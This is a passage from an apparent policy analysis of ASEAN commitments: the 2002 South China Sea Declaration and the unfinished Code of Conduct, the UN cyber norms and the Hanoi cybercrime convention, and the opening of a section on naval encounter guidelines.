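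Governments first took up the idea of a code in the 1990s, after China put up structures on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. By 2000, ASEAN and China had each written a draft, but they could not reconcile them. Vietnam wanted the code to cover the Paracel Islands, which China has fully controlled since 1974. China wanted limits on military exercises and close reconnaissance. The two sides also disagreed about whether a government could arrest fishermen in disputed waters. ASEAN's members disagreed with one another as well, mainly about which area the code should cover, and in 2002 Malaysia suggested settling for a political document. The foreign ministers of ASEAN's ten members at the time and a Chinese vice foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the resulting declaration in Phnom Penh on 4 November.

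In the *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea* (2002), the ASEAN states and China undertake to settle their disputes without threatening or using force. They reaffirm the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty on states' rights in the waters off their coasts. They also promise "self-restraint" in activities that would complicate or escalate disputes, and their one example is not inhabiting uninhabited features. ASEAN's earlier draft would also have ruled out building on those features. Most of the practical measures are optional. Parties notify each other of joint military exercises "on a voluntary basis", and they "may" cooperate on search and rescue. The text has no map or coordinates, so it is unclear which waters it covers.

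The Declaration uses "undertake" several times, as a treaty might, but does not provide for ratification. A treaty database at the National University of Singapore lists its entry into force as "Not Applicable" (CIL, *2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea*). The parties agreed to pursue a code "on the basis of consensus", which gave China the same veto over it that each ASEAN member had. They did not agree on guidelines for carrying out the Declaration, eight brief points in all, until July 2011, partly because China objected to a line about ASEAN's members consulting each other before they met China.

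### What self-restraint did and did not prevent

The parties have kept the specific promise better than the general one. No government is publicly known to have settled or garrisoned an empty reef since 2002. *A Code of Conduct for the South China Sea*, by the Vietnamese legal scholar Nguyen (2017), describes the Declaration as the main means of managing the conflict until 2013. The Declaration probably deserves some credit for the lack of new occupations, though by 2002 the claimants had already taken most of the features worth holding.

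In April 2012, a Philippine warship went to Scarborough Shoal, about 120 nautical miles west of the main Philippine island, to arrest Chinese fishermen. Chinese patrol ships intervened, and vessels from both countries stayed for about two months. The Philippines withdrew its ships in June, but China kept its ships there and has controlled access to the shoal ever since. Neither government moved people onto the shoal, which is the one specific action the Declaration lists as conduct to avoid.

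Collin Koh, a Singapore-based specialist on Asian navies, sees the standoff as the most serious episode since Mischief Reef and links it to Xi Jinping's rise. *Code of Conduct in the South China Sea* (Koh 2026) sets out the history. China could reply that the Philippines escalated first by sending a warship to arrest fishermen. The Declaration offers no way to decide between these accounts.

China's island building exposed the same weakness on a larger scale. From late 2013, China dredged sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, creating roughly 1,300 hectares of land, and built military-length runways on three of them. Chinese personnel had occupied all seven reefs before 2002, so the promise about uninhabited features did not apply. It is hard to see how a new airbase in disputed waters would not "complicate or escalate disputes", but Koh writes that China justified its building as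 self-defence against foreign forces in the area. Vietnam has since greatly enlarged the reefs it holds too.

Force short of gunfire became routine. In May 2014, China moved an oil rig into waters near the Paracels that Vietnam also claims, and for weeks ships from the two countries rammed each other while Chinese vessels fired water cannon. On 5 March 2024, the Chinese coast guard fired water cannon at the *Unaizah May 4*, a boat taking supplies to Philippine troops at Second Thomas Shoal, and injured four of its crew. In May 2025, a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at a Philippine fisheries vessel near Sandy Cay and sideswiped it, as Robles reported in *Now or never?*.

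Most of these ships belonged to coast guards, which are not covered by the rules the region's navies have adopted for chance encounters at sea. A water cannon can injure people and disable a boat, yet a government that uses one can still deny having used armed force. The Declaration's parties promised to consult regularly on how it is observed, but they did not assign anyone to investigate incidents.

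ASEAN's own protests have varied in strength. In September 2016, when Laos was chair, the chair's statement recorded some leaders' concern that land reclamation had "eroded trust and confidence". The Philippine news site Rappler (2017) found that the November 2017 statement was vague and mentioned no such developments. ASEAN and China had just announced the start of negotiations on the Code. Governments that want a negotiation to succeed have a reason to avoid offending the other side, and these negotiations have lasted for years.

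### Phnom Penh, July 2012

ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Phnom Penh in July 2012, a month after the Philippines withdrew from Scarborough Shoal. They normally end their yearly meeting with a joint communiqué on subjects ranging from trade to disaster relief. The Philippines wanted this one to mention the standoff at the shoal. Vietnam wanted it to mention exclusive economic zones, because a Chinese state oil company had just invited bids for blocks off the Vietnamese coast.

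Cambodia was the chair, and its foreign minister, Hor Namhong, who had signed the 2002 Declaration for his country, refused. He said that these were disputes between two states and that the ministers' meeting was not a court. The Indonesian and Singaporean foreign ministers brought him compromise wordings, and he rejected those too. The meeting ended without a communiqué for the first time in ASEAN's forty-five years, so the dispute over a few lines also kept the ministers from issuing the text they had agreed on everything else.

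Many diplomats and commentators blamed China, a large source of aid and investment for Cambodia. This is plausible, though the public record does not show what Chinese officials asked for. Cambodia's government blamed the Philippines and Vietnam, which could have saved the communiqué by dropping their demands. Under consensus, a government that insists on a sentence can block a text just as a government that rejects the sentence can. But most members were willing to accept some compromise wording on the dispute, and Cambodia, which controlled the drafting as chair, stopped them.

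Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, then flew round the region's capitals, and on 20 July ASEAN published six principles on the South China Sea. They called for self-restraint, respect for UNCLOS and an early conclusion of the Code. The rescue showed how much one energetic minister can do without formal power, but he succeeded by leaving out Scarborough Shoal, the subject of the quarrel.

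ASEAN has mostly avoided another public collapse because governments usually drop disputed language before a meeting fails. In July 2016, the ministers met in Vientiane two weeks after a tribunal had ruled against China's claims, and their communiqué did not mention the ruling. Diplomats told reporters that Cambodia had objected to mentioning it.

### The 2016 award

The Philippines brought that case in January 2013. UNCLOS, which both countries had ratified, allows a state to start arbitration on many questions without the other side's cooperation. China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016, the five arbitrators found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources within its dashed line. They also held that no feature in the Spratlys is entitled to its own exclusive economic zone. They found that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration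 and had severely damaged coral reefs. They did not rule on who owns the islands.

The 2016 award binds China and the Philippines, and it is far more precise than anything ASEAN and China have written together. But UNCLOS provides no body to enforce it, and China still rejects the ruling as "illegal, null and void" (Lin and Huynh, *The 2016 South China Sea Award*, 2026). Although the award has given the Philippines and other coastal states a firm legal argument, it has not removed China's ships from Scarborough Shoal.

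China also argued in the case that the 2002 Declaration committed both governments to settle their disputes by negotiation and so ruled out arbitration. The arbitrators rejected this in 2015 because the Declaration was a political document and did not exclude other procedures. Lin and Huynh, researchers at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, think a binding Code could shape later disputes in a similar way.

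Under UNCLOS, a state can lose access to arbitration if it has agreed with the other side to settle the dispute by other means and the agreement excludes any further procedure. A binding Code that confined its parties to negotiation could therefore allow China to revive the argument against arbitration that failed in 2015. A government that wants binding rules to hold China to account might end up with fewer ways to do so.

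### From framework to draft

China became keener on the Code after the ruling. Koh suggests that it wanted to dilute the ruling and keep outside powers out of the dispute. ASEAN's members welcomed the change because they wanted to show that they could handle the region's most visible quarrel. In August 2017, the foreign ministers adopted a framework, a list of headings for the Code.

The framework described "a set of norms to guide the conduct of parties", according to the draft that INQUIRER.net obtained for *Code of Conduct framework not instrument to settle territorial disputes*. The draft did not contain the words "legally binding". It also left out dispute settlement (Viray, *South China Sea code framework skips dispute settlement*, 2017), although ASEAN's own 2012 outline had included a procedure for disputes. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that the Code would not cover areas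 that only two countries dispute, such as Scarborough Shoal (Deogracias, *South China Sea Code will not cover bilaterally disputed areas*, 2017). On that view, the Code would not apply where the most serious confrontation since 2002 had begun.

In 2018, the negotiators combined all their proposals into a single draft that was closer to a collection of national positions than to an agreed text. As Koh reads them, China's proposed terms would have given it a veto over ASEAN members' military exercises with outside powers and their joint development of marine resources with outsiders. Some ASEAN governments resisted this as an attack on their sovereignty. Vietnam wanted the code to cover the Paracels, but other ASEAN members agreed with China that those islands concern only Beijing and Hanoi.

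Vietnam was also the only party that tried to define "militarization". The lack of a definition has already caused trouble. In 2015, Xi told Barack Obama that China did not intend to pursue militarization in the South China Sea, and China and the United States have since accused each other of militarizing it. If the Code banned militarization without defining it, China could claim that a Philippine exercise with the United States broke the ban, and the Philippines could claim the same about a Chinese runway. Koh described the draft in *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #2* as general principles and proposals without a clear plan of action.

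Negotiators then worked through the draft in "readings", each a pass through the whole text. They finished the first in 2019 and the second in 2023, after the pandemic had stopped them meeting in person. They have since completed the third. In 2018 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, had proposed finishing the code within three years. Negotiators missed that target, and in 2023 ASEAN and China agreed to try to finish by 2026.

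### The missed deadline of 2026

The Philippines, the ASEAN member with the most frequent confrontations with China, took the chair for 2026 and made the Code a priority. Some observers had doubts from the beginning. Chatham House's *With the Philippines as ASEAN chair* (2025) said the parties were unlikely to reach an agreement in 2026. In *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, the Washington think tank CSIS called Manila's emphasis on the Code "largely rhetorical".

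ASEAN and China did make an effort to finish the Code in 2026. In January, ASEAN's foreign ministers promised to try to conclude it "within 2026", according to ANTARA's *ASEAN aims to complete South China Sea COC by 2026* (2026). Senior officials from both sides adopted a roadmap the same month, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The working group that drafts the text held its fifty-first meeting from 30 January to 1 February and had reached its fifty-seventh by 21 August, according to the ministry's *The 57th Meeting of the ASEAN-China Joint Working Group* (2026). In July, the ministry still said that all sides expected to conclude the Code within the year.

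On 15 November, at the ASEAN summit in Manila, the Philippine foreign secretary, Ma. Theresa Lazaro, announced that there would be no Code in 2026. *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (Cepeda, 2026), the most detailed account, reports that negotiators had held nine rounds of talks and two senior officials' meetings during the year and had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs in the draft. They had settled one of four main outstanding issues, the relationship between the Code and the 2002 Declaration, by agreeing that the Code will build on the Declaration's principles and add more effective provisions.

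The Code's legal status and geographical scope remained unresolved. Diplomats told the Associated Press that the definition of sensitive terms was another sticking point; this is probably the fourth issue. Lazaro thought the remaining work might take another five or six months, and Singapore, the chair for 2027, inherits it.

Malaysia coordinates ASEAN's relations with China and has co-chaired the talks. That role ends in July 2027, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. If the talks run more than a few months past Lazaro's estimate, they will have a new co-chair as well as a new ASEAN chair.

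Two days after Lazaro's announcement, President Marcos put progress at 85 to 90%, as Oliquino reported in *ASEAN-China code of conduct nears completion on last day of summit* (2026). No public account explains the difference. Estimates of the starting point also differ. Malaysia's foreign minister said in January that the parties had agreed on 70% of the draft, whereas Lazaro, quoted by Galaura in *No South China Sea code under PH's ASEAN chairship* (2026), put the figure before the Philippine chairmanship at about 50%. Measured to Lazaro's announced figure, the year's intensive talks added ten percentage points from Malaysia's starting point or about thirty from hers.

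Even an exact count of agreed paragraphs would be a poor measure of how close the Code is to completion, because a paragraph on marine science counts as much as one on which waters the Code covers. Most paragraphs could be agreed while the main disputes remain open. Those disputes also affect paragraphs that are already provisionally settled. A government that accepted a sentence on the assumption that the Code would be political may want to reopen it if the Code becomes a treaty.

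### Why the last questions are hard

China presents the year as a success. Zong Haihe's commentary in China Military Online, *Code of Conduct in South China Sea a vivid practice of multilateralism* (2026), describes steady progress since 2017 and meetings more frequent than ever, and warns countries outside the region not to use the Code as a pretext to interfere. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in Manila that the Code would provide "a solid institutional guarantee for lasting peace" (Xinhua, *China looks forward to early conclusion of COC in South China Sea*, 2026).

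This account is partly true. China took part in every round and accepted more meetings than in any earlier year. Many large states, like China, would want to limit foreign navies near their coasts. But China risks little by negotiating, since it controls Scarborough Shoal and its artificial islands whether or not the talks succeed.

The Philippines wants the Code to be legally binding, and ASEAN's leaders renewed their push for this at their Cebu summit in May. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the parties should focus on consensus and remove interference, according to China Daily's Zhao (2026). Koh had the impression in June that China and ASEAN all wanted a binding Code, but Lazaro's list of open issues in November suggests that this agreement did not extend to the details.

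Some of the hesitation comes from inside ASEAN. Lazaro noted that a binding Code could require ratification by certain member states. In the Philippines, treaties need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, where any wording that seemed to weaken the 2016 award would meet strong opposition. If the Code needed ratification by all its parties to take effect, a single legislature could hold it up. A lower threshold, like the one in the 1995 nuclear treaty, would work only if China's ratification were required, because a Code in force without China would not serve its main purpose.

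Koh told Reuters that ASEAN's members also disagree about where the code should apply, and he expected the remaining gaps to require "major concessions" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct*, 2026). The disagreement affects more than Vietnam's position on the Paracels, because nobody can establish a breach of a rule on conduct at sea without knowing where the rule applies.

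Several analysts would rather have no Code than a weak one. Aries Arugay, a Philippine political scientist, told Cepeda that a weak Code could constrain the Philippines and other claimants without meaningfully restricting China. Dindo Manhit, who heads a Manila research institute, said he would do without a Code that sacrificed the country's maritime rights. Koh took the same view in *A weak South China Sea code of conduct* (2026). According to Fulcrum's *The Elusive Code*, the real danger is a weak Code that makes the job look finished.

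Asialink's *Stability without settlement* argues for a more modest Code that would manage behaviour while the claims stay unresolved. Lin and Huynh likewise think clear procedures for communication and consultation could matter as much as legal obligations. A working hotline and an agreed way to report collisions could save lives even while ownership of the reefs remains disputed.

A voluntary Code with vague promises would leave matters roughly where the 2002 Declaration left them. A binding Code with vague promises would be worse for the smaller claimants if it also limited their exercises with outside navies or closed off arbitration, because they would give up something definite in return for promises that no one could enforce. It is reassuring that the parties reaffirmed in the provisional text that they would settle disputes under international law, including UNCLOS. The main concern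 is China's proposal on outside powers.

9DASHLINE's *The South China Sea Code as a test of ASEAN's agency* describes a stronger, "thick" Code with rules on unsafe manoeuvres, coast guard conduct and rapid contact after an incident. Such rules could also cover uncrewed vessels. Koh doubts, however, that China would accept an ASEAN-led body to check and enforce compliance. Without such institutions, he argues, it hardly matters whether the Code is legally binding. That goes slightly too far, since a binding rule would at least give an injured state a legal claim, but the 2016 award shows how little such a claim can achieve by itself.

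### The five tests

Until the Code is ready, ASEAN and China will keep following the 2002 Declaration under what Marcos called a "tacit agreement", as Galaura reported in *ASEAN, China reaffirm 2002 South China Sea pact* (2026).

| Test | The 2002 Declaration | The Code, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | No | Undecided |
| Is it precise? | Only on inhabiting empty features. It does not define its area | Not yet. Its area and some key terms remain open |
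| Who checks? | The parties consult each other, and nobody investigates | The parties have announced no checking body |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing in the text | The 2017 framework left out dispute settlement, and the parties have announced no penalties |
| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Yes, China and every ASEAN claimant. Taiwan and outside navies are not parties | Not yet. China and ASEAN are negotiating, without the outside powers |

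These results are nearly the reverse of those for the 1995 treaty, partly because of who drafted the texts. ASEAN wrote the nuclear treaty without the nuclear powers, so it got strict rules that those powers have not accepted. It has written its South China Sea texts with China, so China signed the Declaration and can block any clause of the Code it dislikes.

ASEAN's members could instead write a binding code for themselves and invite China to join later. It could help prevent clashes between, say, Vietnamese and Malaysian patrol boats and give the ASEAN claimants a common position. But it would not bind the Chinese coast guard, and the governments that value good relations with Beijing would have to agree to it first.

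## Voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

ASEAN's governments avoided a dispute over whether their cyberspace rules should be legally binding, because they adopted United Nations rules that were already labelled voluntary. ASEAN and China are still arguing about whether their South China Sea code of conduct should be binding. Since adopting the cyberspace rules, ASEAN's governments have created supporting measures, including a checklist, a regional response team and a military cyber centre, but they have not given anyone the job of determining whether a government has broken the rules.

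### The eleven norms

In 2015, a UN group of experts from twenty governments agreed on eleven norms for how states should use information and communications technologies (ICTs). Malaysia was the only Southeast Asian country represented in the group. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus the same year. They describe what states should and should not do in peacetime but create no legal duties.

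Under one norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals, or disrupts the services it provides. But the norm covers only activity contrary to the state's "obligations under international law", so a government that believes its operation is lawful can say that the norm does not apply.

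Under another norm, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". A government that has not noticed hackers using servers on its territory does not breach this norm, and one that has noticed them can deny it. In law, an internationally wrongful act is a breach of international law for which a state is responsible, so the norm, read literally, does not cover a private gang that steals money from people abroad.

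Under a third norm, a government should respond to "appropriate" requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. It should also respond, with due regard for sovereignty, when another state asks it to curb harmful activity coming from its territory. The norm does not require it to grant these requests.

The remaining eight cover security cooperation, weighing all the evidence after an incident, fighting crime and terrorism, human rights, protecting a state's own infrastructure, secure supply chains, reporting software flaws, and not interfering with other countries' computer emergency teams. None of the eleven bans espionage as such. A foreign service that copies a ministry's emails without damaging anything may break that country's criminal law, but it is hard to identify a norm it has clearly breached.

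### What ASEAN built on them

The UN experts' talks on how to carry out the norms broke down in 2017 (RSIS, 2018). In September 2018, at an informal conference in Singapore, ASEAN's ministers responsible for cybersecurity subscribed "in principle" to all eleven norms, which made ASEAN the first regional organisation to do so. Priyandita's *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour* attributes the decision to a fear that states' misuse of information and communications technologies would hold back the region's digital economy.

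Progress was slow at first. A draft of ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy for 2021 to 2025 put Malaysia and Singapore in charge of drawing up a long-term roadmap at a comfortable pace. A committee to coordinate cybersecurity across ASEAN's ministerial bodies first met in November 2020. The main product, a checklist of steps for each norm, came out in October 2024, six years after ASEAN subscribed to the norms. Malaysia, as chair in 2025, then started work on a regional action plan to guide ASEAN bodies in carrying out the norms.

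ASEAN also launched a regional computer emergency response team (CERT) in October 2024. National CERTs help organisations such as banks and ministries respond to cyberattacks. The regional team links these national teams but has no power to investigate governments. Its eight functions include sharing information, running training and exercises, and working with universities and industry (RSIS, 2024).

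The defence ministers have their own cyber bodies. In 2021 they approved the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence in Singapore, which shares information on cyber threats and disinformation among armed forces. The ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, a Malaysian initiative, connects the members' military cyber operations centres. The ministers' 2025 statement on AI also gives the cyber bodies a role in AI. In July 2026, CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) reported that Singapore would host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise alongside its yearly Digital Defence Symposium.

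Exercises of this kind are useful mainly because they introduce people to one another. An officer in Manila who has practised with a counterpart in Jakarta knows whom to call in a crisis, but neither officer learns from the exercise what the other's offensive unit is doing.

### One norm, ministry by ministry

ASEAN (2025) published the checklist with help from two UN bodies. It groups its suggestions under policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomacy headings, and names the agencies that should look at each.

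Suppose hackers shut down a hospital network in Malaysia, using servers rented in a neighbouring country. Long before the attack, the neighbour's cybersecurity agency should have adopted a policy on misuse of its networks and reviewed it regularly. It should have a national CERT, templates for reporting incidents, written procedures for dealing with them, and constant monitoring for threats. The justice ministry should have trained its lawyers in "due diligence", the idea that a state must take reasonable care to stop harm coming from its territory. The interior ministry should have police who can find and arrest the hackers, and the foreign ministry should already know its counterparts.

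If Malaysia suffers a cyberattack from a neighbour's territory, the norm calls for it to notify the neighbour. The neighbour should acknowledge receipt, which does not imply agreement with Malaysia's account, and make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether anyone has committed an internationally wrongful act. These three steps are the most concrete part of the norm. A government that followed them would be behaving well, and an outsider could tell whether it had sent the acknowledgement.

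But every step in the checklist is optional. States "do not need to implement all steps" and should weigh them against national priorities and capacities. The checklist sets no deadlines. Governments may share their experience of carrying out the norms, but they have no duty to report to ASEAN on what they have done.

The checklist also contains little about the armed forces. Its general list of agencies for the five headings includes cybersecurity agencies, the justice and interior ministries and the foreign ministry, but not the defence ministry. The military appears under the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, where the checklist recommends that governments agree internally that organisations with offensive capabilities will not break the norm. The same passage suggests independent oversight, "domestic or regional", by courts, parliaments or administrative bodies. Regional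 oversight of members' cyber units would be a large step for ASEAN, and no regional body for this exists.

### What changed in conduct

The most detailed evidence comes from the Stimson Center's *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* (2026). The Washington institute interviewed officials from Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, and brought them together for a workshop in Bangkok in April 2025. All five governments had written many of the norms into their strategies and laws. They emphasised protecting infrastructure, preventing misuse of networks and cooperating against cybercrime, and had done less on human rights.

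The Philippines was applying the norms in phases because it lacked staff. It especially needed more capacity for the norms on protecting its own infrastructure and answering requests for help. Thailand was reviewing its cybersecurity action plan against the checklist. In Laos, the norms form part of a digital economy plan that runs to 2040. The countries' starting points also differ widely. The International Telecommunication Union's 2024 cybersecurity index, which has five tiers, placed the Philippines in the second, Brunei and Myanmar in the third, and Cambodia and Laos in the fourth.

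Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Stimson Center lists a 2017 sub-decree on digital signatures among the instruments through which Cambodia promotes the norms. Its list for Vietnam includes a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly passed in June 2018. Both came before ASEAN subscribed to the norms, so the subscription cannot have caused them. Governments that wanted safer networks would have passed many of these laws anyway, and it is difficult to say how much the norms added.

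Governments have been slower to explain how they think international law applies to their own conduct online. More than 37 countries had published a position by late 2025, but the Stimson Center counted only two ASEAN members among them, Singapore (2021) and Thailand (2025). Unlike the African Union and the European Union, ASEAN has not adopted a common position. The obstacles include rivalry between ministries and some officials' worry that publishing a position would look like siding with the West on how to govern the internet.

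A government can attribute a cyberattack, meaning establish who carried it out, privately or in public. ASEAN has never collectively and publicly blamed a state for a cyber operation. In July 2025, a Singaporean minister said the hacking group UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Security researchers have linked the group to China, but the minister did not name a country.

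The Bangkok workshop showed some of the reasoning behind such caution. Officials worked through an imaginary attack that destroyed critical infrastructure and grew into a regional crisis. All five countries' teams said they would weigh technical evidence, law and strategic interest before blaming anyone, and would also use diplomatic channels. One government, which the researchers do not name, had already faced real intrusions that its investigators traced to servers in a foreign country. Its officials declined to confirm that the foreign government was involved, and welcomed that government's offer to cooperate. They were partly being prudent, since anyone can rent a server abroad. The workshop was informal, and ministers might behave differently in a real crisis.

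For years, security companies and researchers have reported Chinese-linked espionage against the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia. The targets reportedly included organisations involved in negotiating the South China Sea Code, so China may have been reading the other side's papers. The Stimson Center also records Russian and North Korean operations in the region, as well as American surveillance. The norms do not ban spying, so most of this activity would be hard to present as a breach even if a government were willing to name the state responsible.

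The border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia tested the norms between two ASEAN members. In June 2025, a Cambodian hacktivist group flooded Thai government and military websites with traffic. The Thai military condemned the campaign and named the group, which was unusual. A month later, hackers took hundreds of gigabytes of data from Cambodian government agencies. Both governments had subscribed to the norm on misuse of territory. If either notified the other in the way the checklist suggests, it did so privately. The attacks did less harm than the artillery, but they came from the kind of dispute in which neighbours would need the norms to work.

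### Scam compounds and the Hanoi convention

The region's largest cyber problem is crime. Gangs in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminal networks took between $18 billion and $37 billion from victims in East and Southeast Asia in 2023. The norm on territory fits these crimes badly because the gangs are private. The norm on crime is only that states should "consider how best to cooperate".

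ASEAN's ministers on transnational crime responded with a declaration on cybercrime and online scams, which is also not binding. At their Cebu summit in May 2026, ASEAN's leaders welcomed practical work under it and linked it to their existing plan against human trafficking. But ASEAN's members have been willing to make binding law on crime, with treaties on human trafficking, help with each other's criminal investigations and, most recently, extradition.

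They also joined a global treaty, the *UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Russian diplomats first proposed such a convention in 2017, and governments approved the text by consensus in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 71 states and the European Union signed at the two-day ceremony, according to the United Nations. Parties must criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems and online fraud, and must help one another collect electronic evidence. Ninety days after the fortieth ratification, the convention becomes law for those that have ratified it.

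Seven ASEAN members signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi: Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Indonesia, which had helped to write the convention, signed in late September 2026 (Lai 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*). *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (Agusman and Rosandry 2026) urged it to ratify before criminal syndicates outpaced the law. Myanmar, Singapore and Timor-Leste had not signed by late June 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Singapore's absence is notable because it has done as much as any member to promote the voluntary norms.

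Vietnam ratified the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 17 April 2026, the first country in Southeast Asia and the third in the world to do so, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It made a reservation opting out of Article 63(2), as the convention allows. That clause lets one party take another to arbitration over a dispute about the convention and, if they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration, to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan and Qatar, the two countries that ratified before Vietnam, also opted out.

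Ratification has been slow elsewhere. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, expected after the ceremony that the convention would soon reach forty ratifications, but it had only three by late June 2026. In January 2026 governments also failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the convention, mainly because they differed over what part outside groups could play (Anjum and Abdalla 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). China and Russia have proposed a further protocol with more offences. China's list includes deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia's includes extremism and "offenses involving historical content". The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a real gap before adding offences.

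Most ASEAN governments could accept a binding treaty on cybercrime because it targets private criminals. They have never publicly negotiated one on their own conduct in cyberspace. The size of the forum does not explain the difference, because ASEAN's members also sign regional treaties on crime. The Hanoi convention gives police and prosecutors more power. It also lets a government refuse requests for help that would harm its sovereignty or security, and opt out of having disputes settled in court. Critics fear that governments will abuse the convention's broad language, which also makes it attractive to some governments.

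A treaty on state conduct would restrict members' own spies and cyber units. A member would have to disclose what those units can do to prove it had complied, and would have to accuse China, the United States or Russia in public to use the treaty against them. Several members would also have to answer for what happens on their territory. This could be uncomfortable in the case of the scam compounds, because neighbouring governments would have to criticise the ones best placed to close them.

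### Capacity or consequences

Defenders of ASEAN's approach argue that a government that cannot detect an intrusion cannot stop hackers from using its networks or help a neighbour whose hospitals are under attack. A treaty would not give it that ability, but training, equipment and a working CERT would. The Stimson Center calls this "positive accountability", meaning that states get help and incentives to keep their promises rather than threats when they break them. RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) reports considerable progress on norms, law, capacity and confidence-building, but lists clearer legal positions and better communication among the remaining tasks.

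Defenders also argue that the checklist gives police ministries, telecoms regulators and foreign ministries a common vocabulary, since their officials rarely use the same terms. They add that repeated meetings make it normal to discuss subjects that governments once treated as purely internal. These benefits are plausible but would be hard to measure even if they were large.

The argument from capacity is strong for norms that require governments to act but weak for norms that require restraint. A government needs money and engineers to protect its own power stations, but not to refrain from attacking another country's. Whether it refrains depends on what it expects to happen if it is caught. ASEAN's checklists and exercises are therefore best suited to the duties on which members already agree.

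In *After the Checklist*, Priyandita (2026), an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the checklist "a genuine achievement" but warns that it could become a yearly box-ticking ritual. The region has no shared process for deciding whether a government has breached a norm, and no agreed response to a breach. The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement*, on the institute's website, makes the milder criticism that the difficulty lies in carrying out the norms, not in adopting them.

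He proposes that members build a collective ability to attribute attacks in stages. They would first pool forensic skills and agree on a voluntary standard of evidence. They would then practise by attributing attacks to criminals and proxy groups, privately at first. Willing members could start without the rest and would agree in advance on responses ranging from diplomatic protests to coordinated indictments. He accepts that it is unrealistic for now to expect all eleven members to condemn a state jointly, because their relations with the country most often implicated differ too much.

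The first stage looks achievable, and it would be useful even if ASEAN never blamed anyone, because better forensics also help to stop attacks. The later stages are harder. Members can agree that a ransomware gang is guilty without facing diplomatic consequences, so success against gangs would be weak evidence of how they would treat a state. A small group of members could go further, but its findings would not be ASEAN's, and a government outside the group could dismiss them. Still, findings from two or three governments using the same standard of evidence would be harder to dismiss than findings from one.

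### The five tests

| Test | The eleven norms, as ASEAN adopted them | The Hanoi convention |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | No | Yes, for states that ratify, once forty have done so. Vietnam was the only ASEAN member to have ratified by late June 2026 |
| Is it precise? | Partly. States decide for themselves what counts as critical infrastructure and as "knowingly" supporting an attack | Mostly, though critics find its language too broad |
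| Who checks? | Nobody. Sharing experience is voluntary | A conference of the parties, whose rules governments have not yet agreed |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing in the norms or the checklist | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out, as Vietnam has |
| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Yes. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus | Partly. China and Russia signed in Hanoi, but the United States did not |

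The norms are the most widely accepted of the commitments examined so far, but they are among the weakest on checking compliance and responding to violations. This fits the pattern of the Treaty of Amity, which outside powers could join while giving up little. The checklist also shows that ASEAN can do a great deal of practical work on a voluntary text, since it is far more detailed than anything the parties to the 2002 Declaration produced in that agreement's first two decades.

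The lack of a reporting duty is probably the easiest gap to close. The checklist already breaks each norm into steps that a government either has or has not taken, so members could agree to a short yearly report on them as a political commitment, without a treaty, an inspector or an accusation. The reports would show which governments had built a CERT or trained their police, but they would not reveal a secret operation against a neighbour's power grid, because no government would report one.

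## Guidelines for military encounters in the air and at sea

ASEAN has voluntary rules for military pilots and ships' captains, whereas its cyberspace checklist has little to do with the armed forces. In September 2016, ASEAN and China agreed to apply a code for naval encounters in the South China Sea. ASEAN's defence ministers then adopted Guidelines for Air Military Encounters in October 2018 and Guidelines for Maritime Interaction in July 2019. These are the closest ASEAN has to rules on how armed forces behave towards each other. When the ministers adopted the maritime guidelines, ASEAN was still looking forward, in a joint declaration, to the first reading of the South China Sea Code.

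### The navies' code

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum where navy chiefs meet every two years, rather than from ASEAN. New Zealand first proposed it in 1994, according to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014). *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014) reports that China was the only member to reject it in 2012, because the word "code" sounded legally binding. Two years later, 21 navies approved it in Qingdao, China. It was still called a code, but the text now stated twice that it was not legally binding.

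A bilingual Japanese transcription, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), reproduces the 2014 version of the code. Under the code, captains should keep a safe distance from other countries' ships, but it gives no figure. They are to judge the distance from visibility, traffic, wind, current, both ships' handling, engine reliability, crew training and the other ship's apparent intentions. This is sensible because the safe distance varies with conditions, but it also means that an outsider could call only the most extreme cases a breach.

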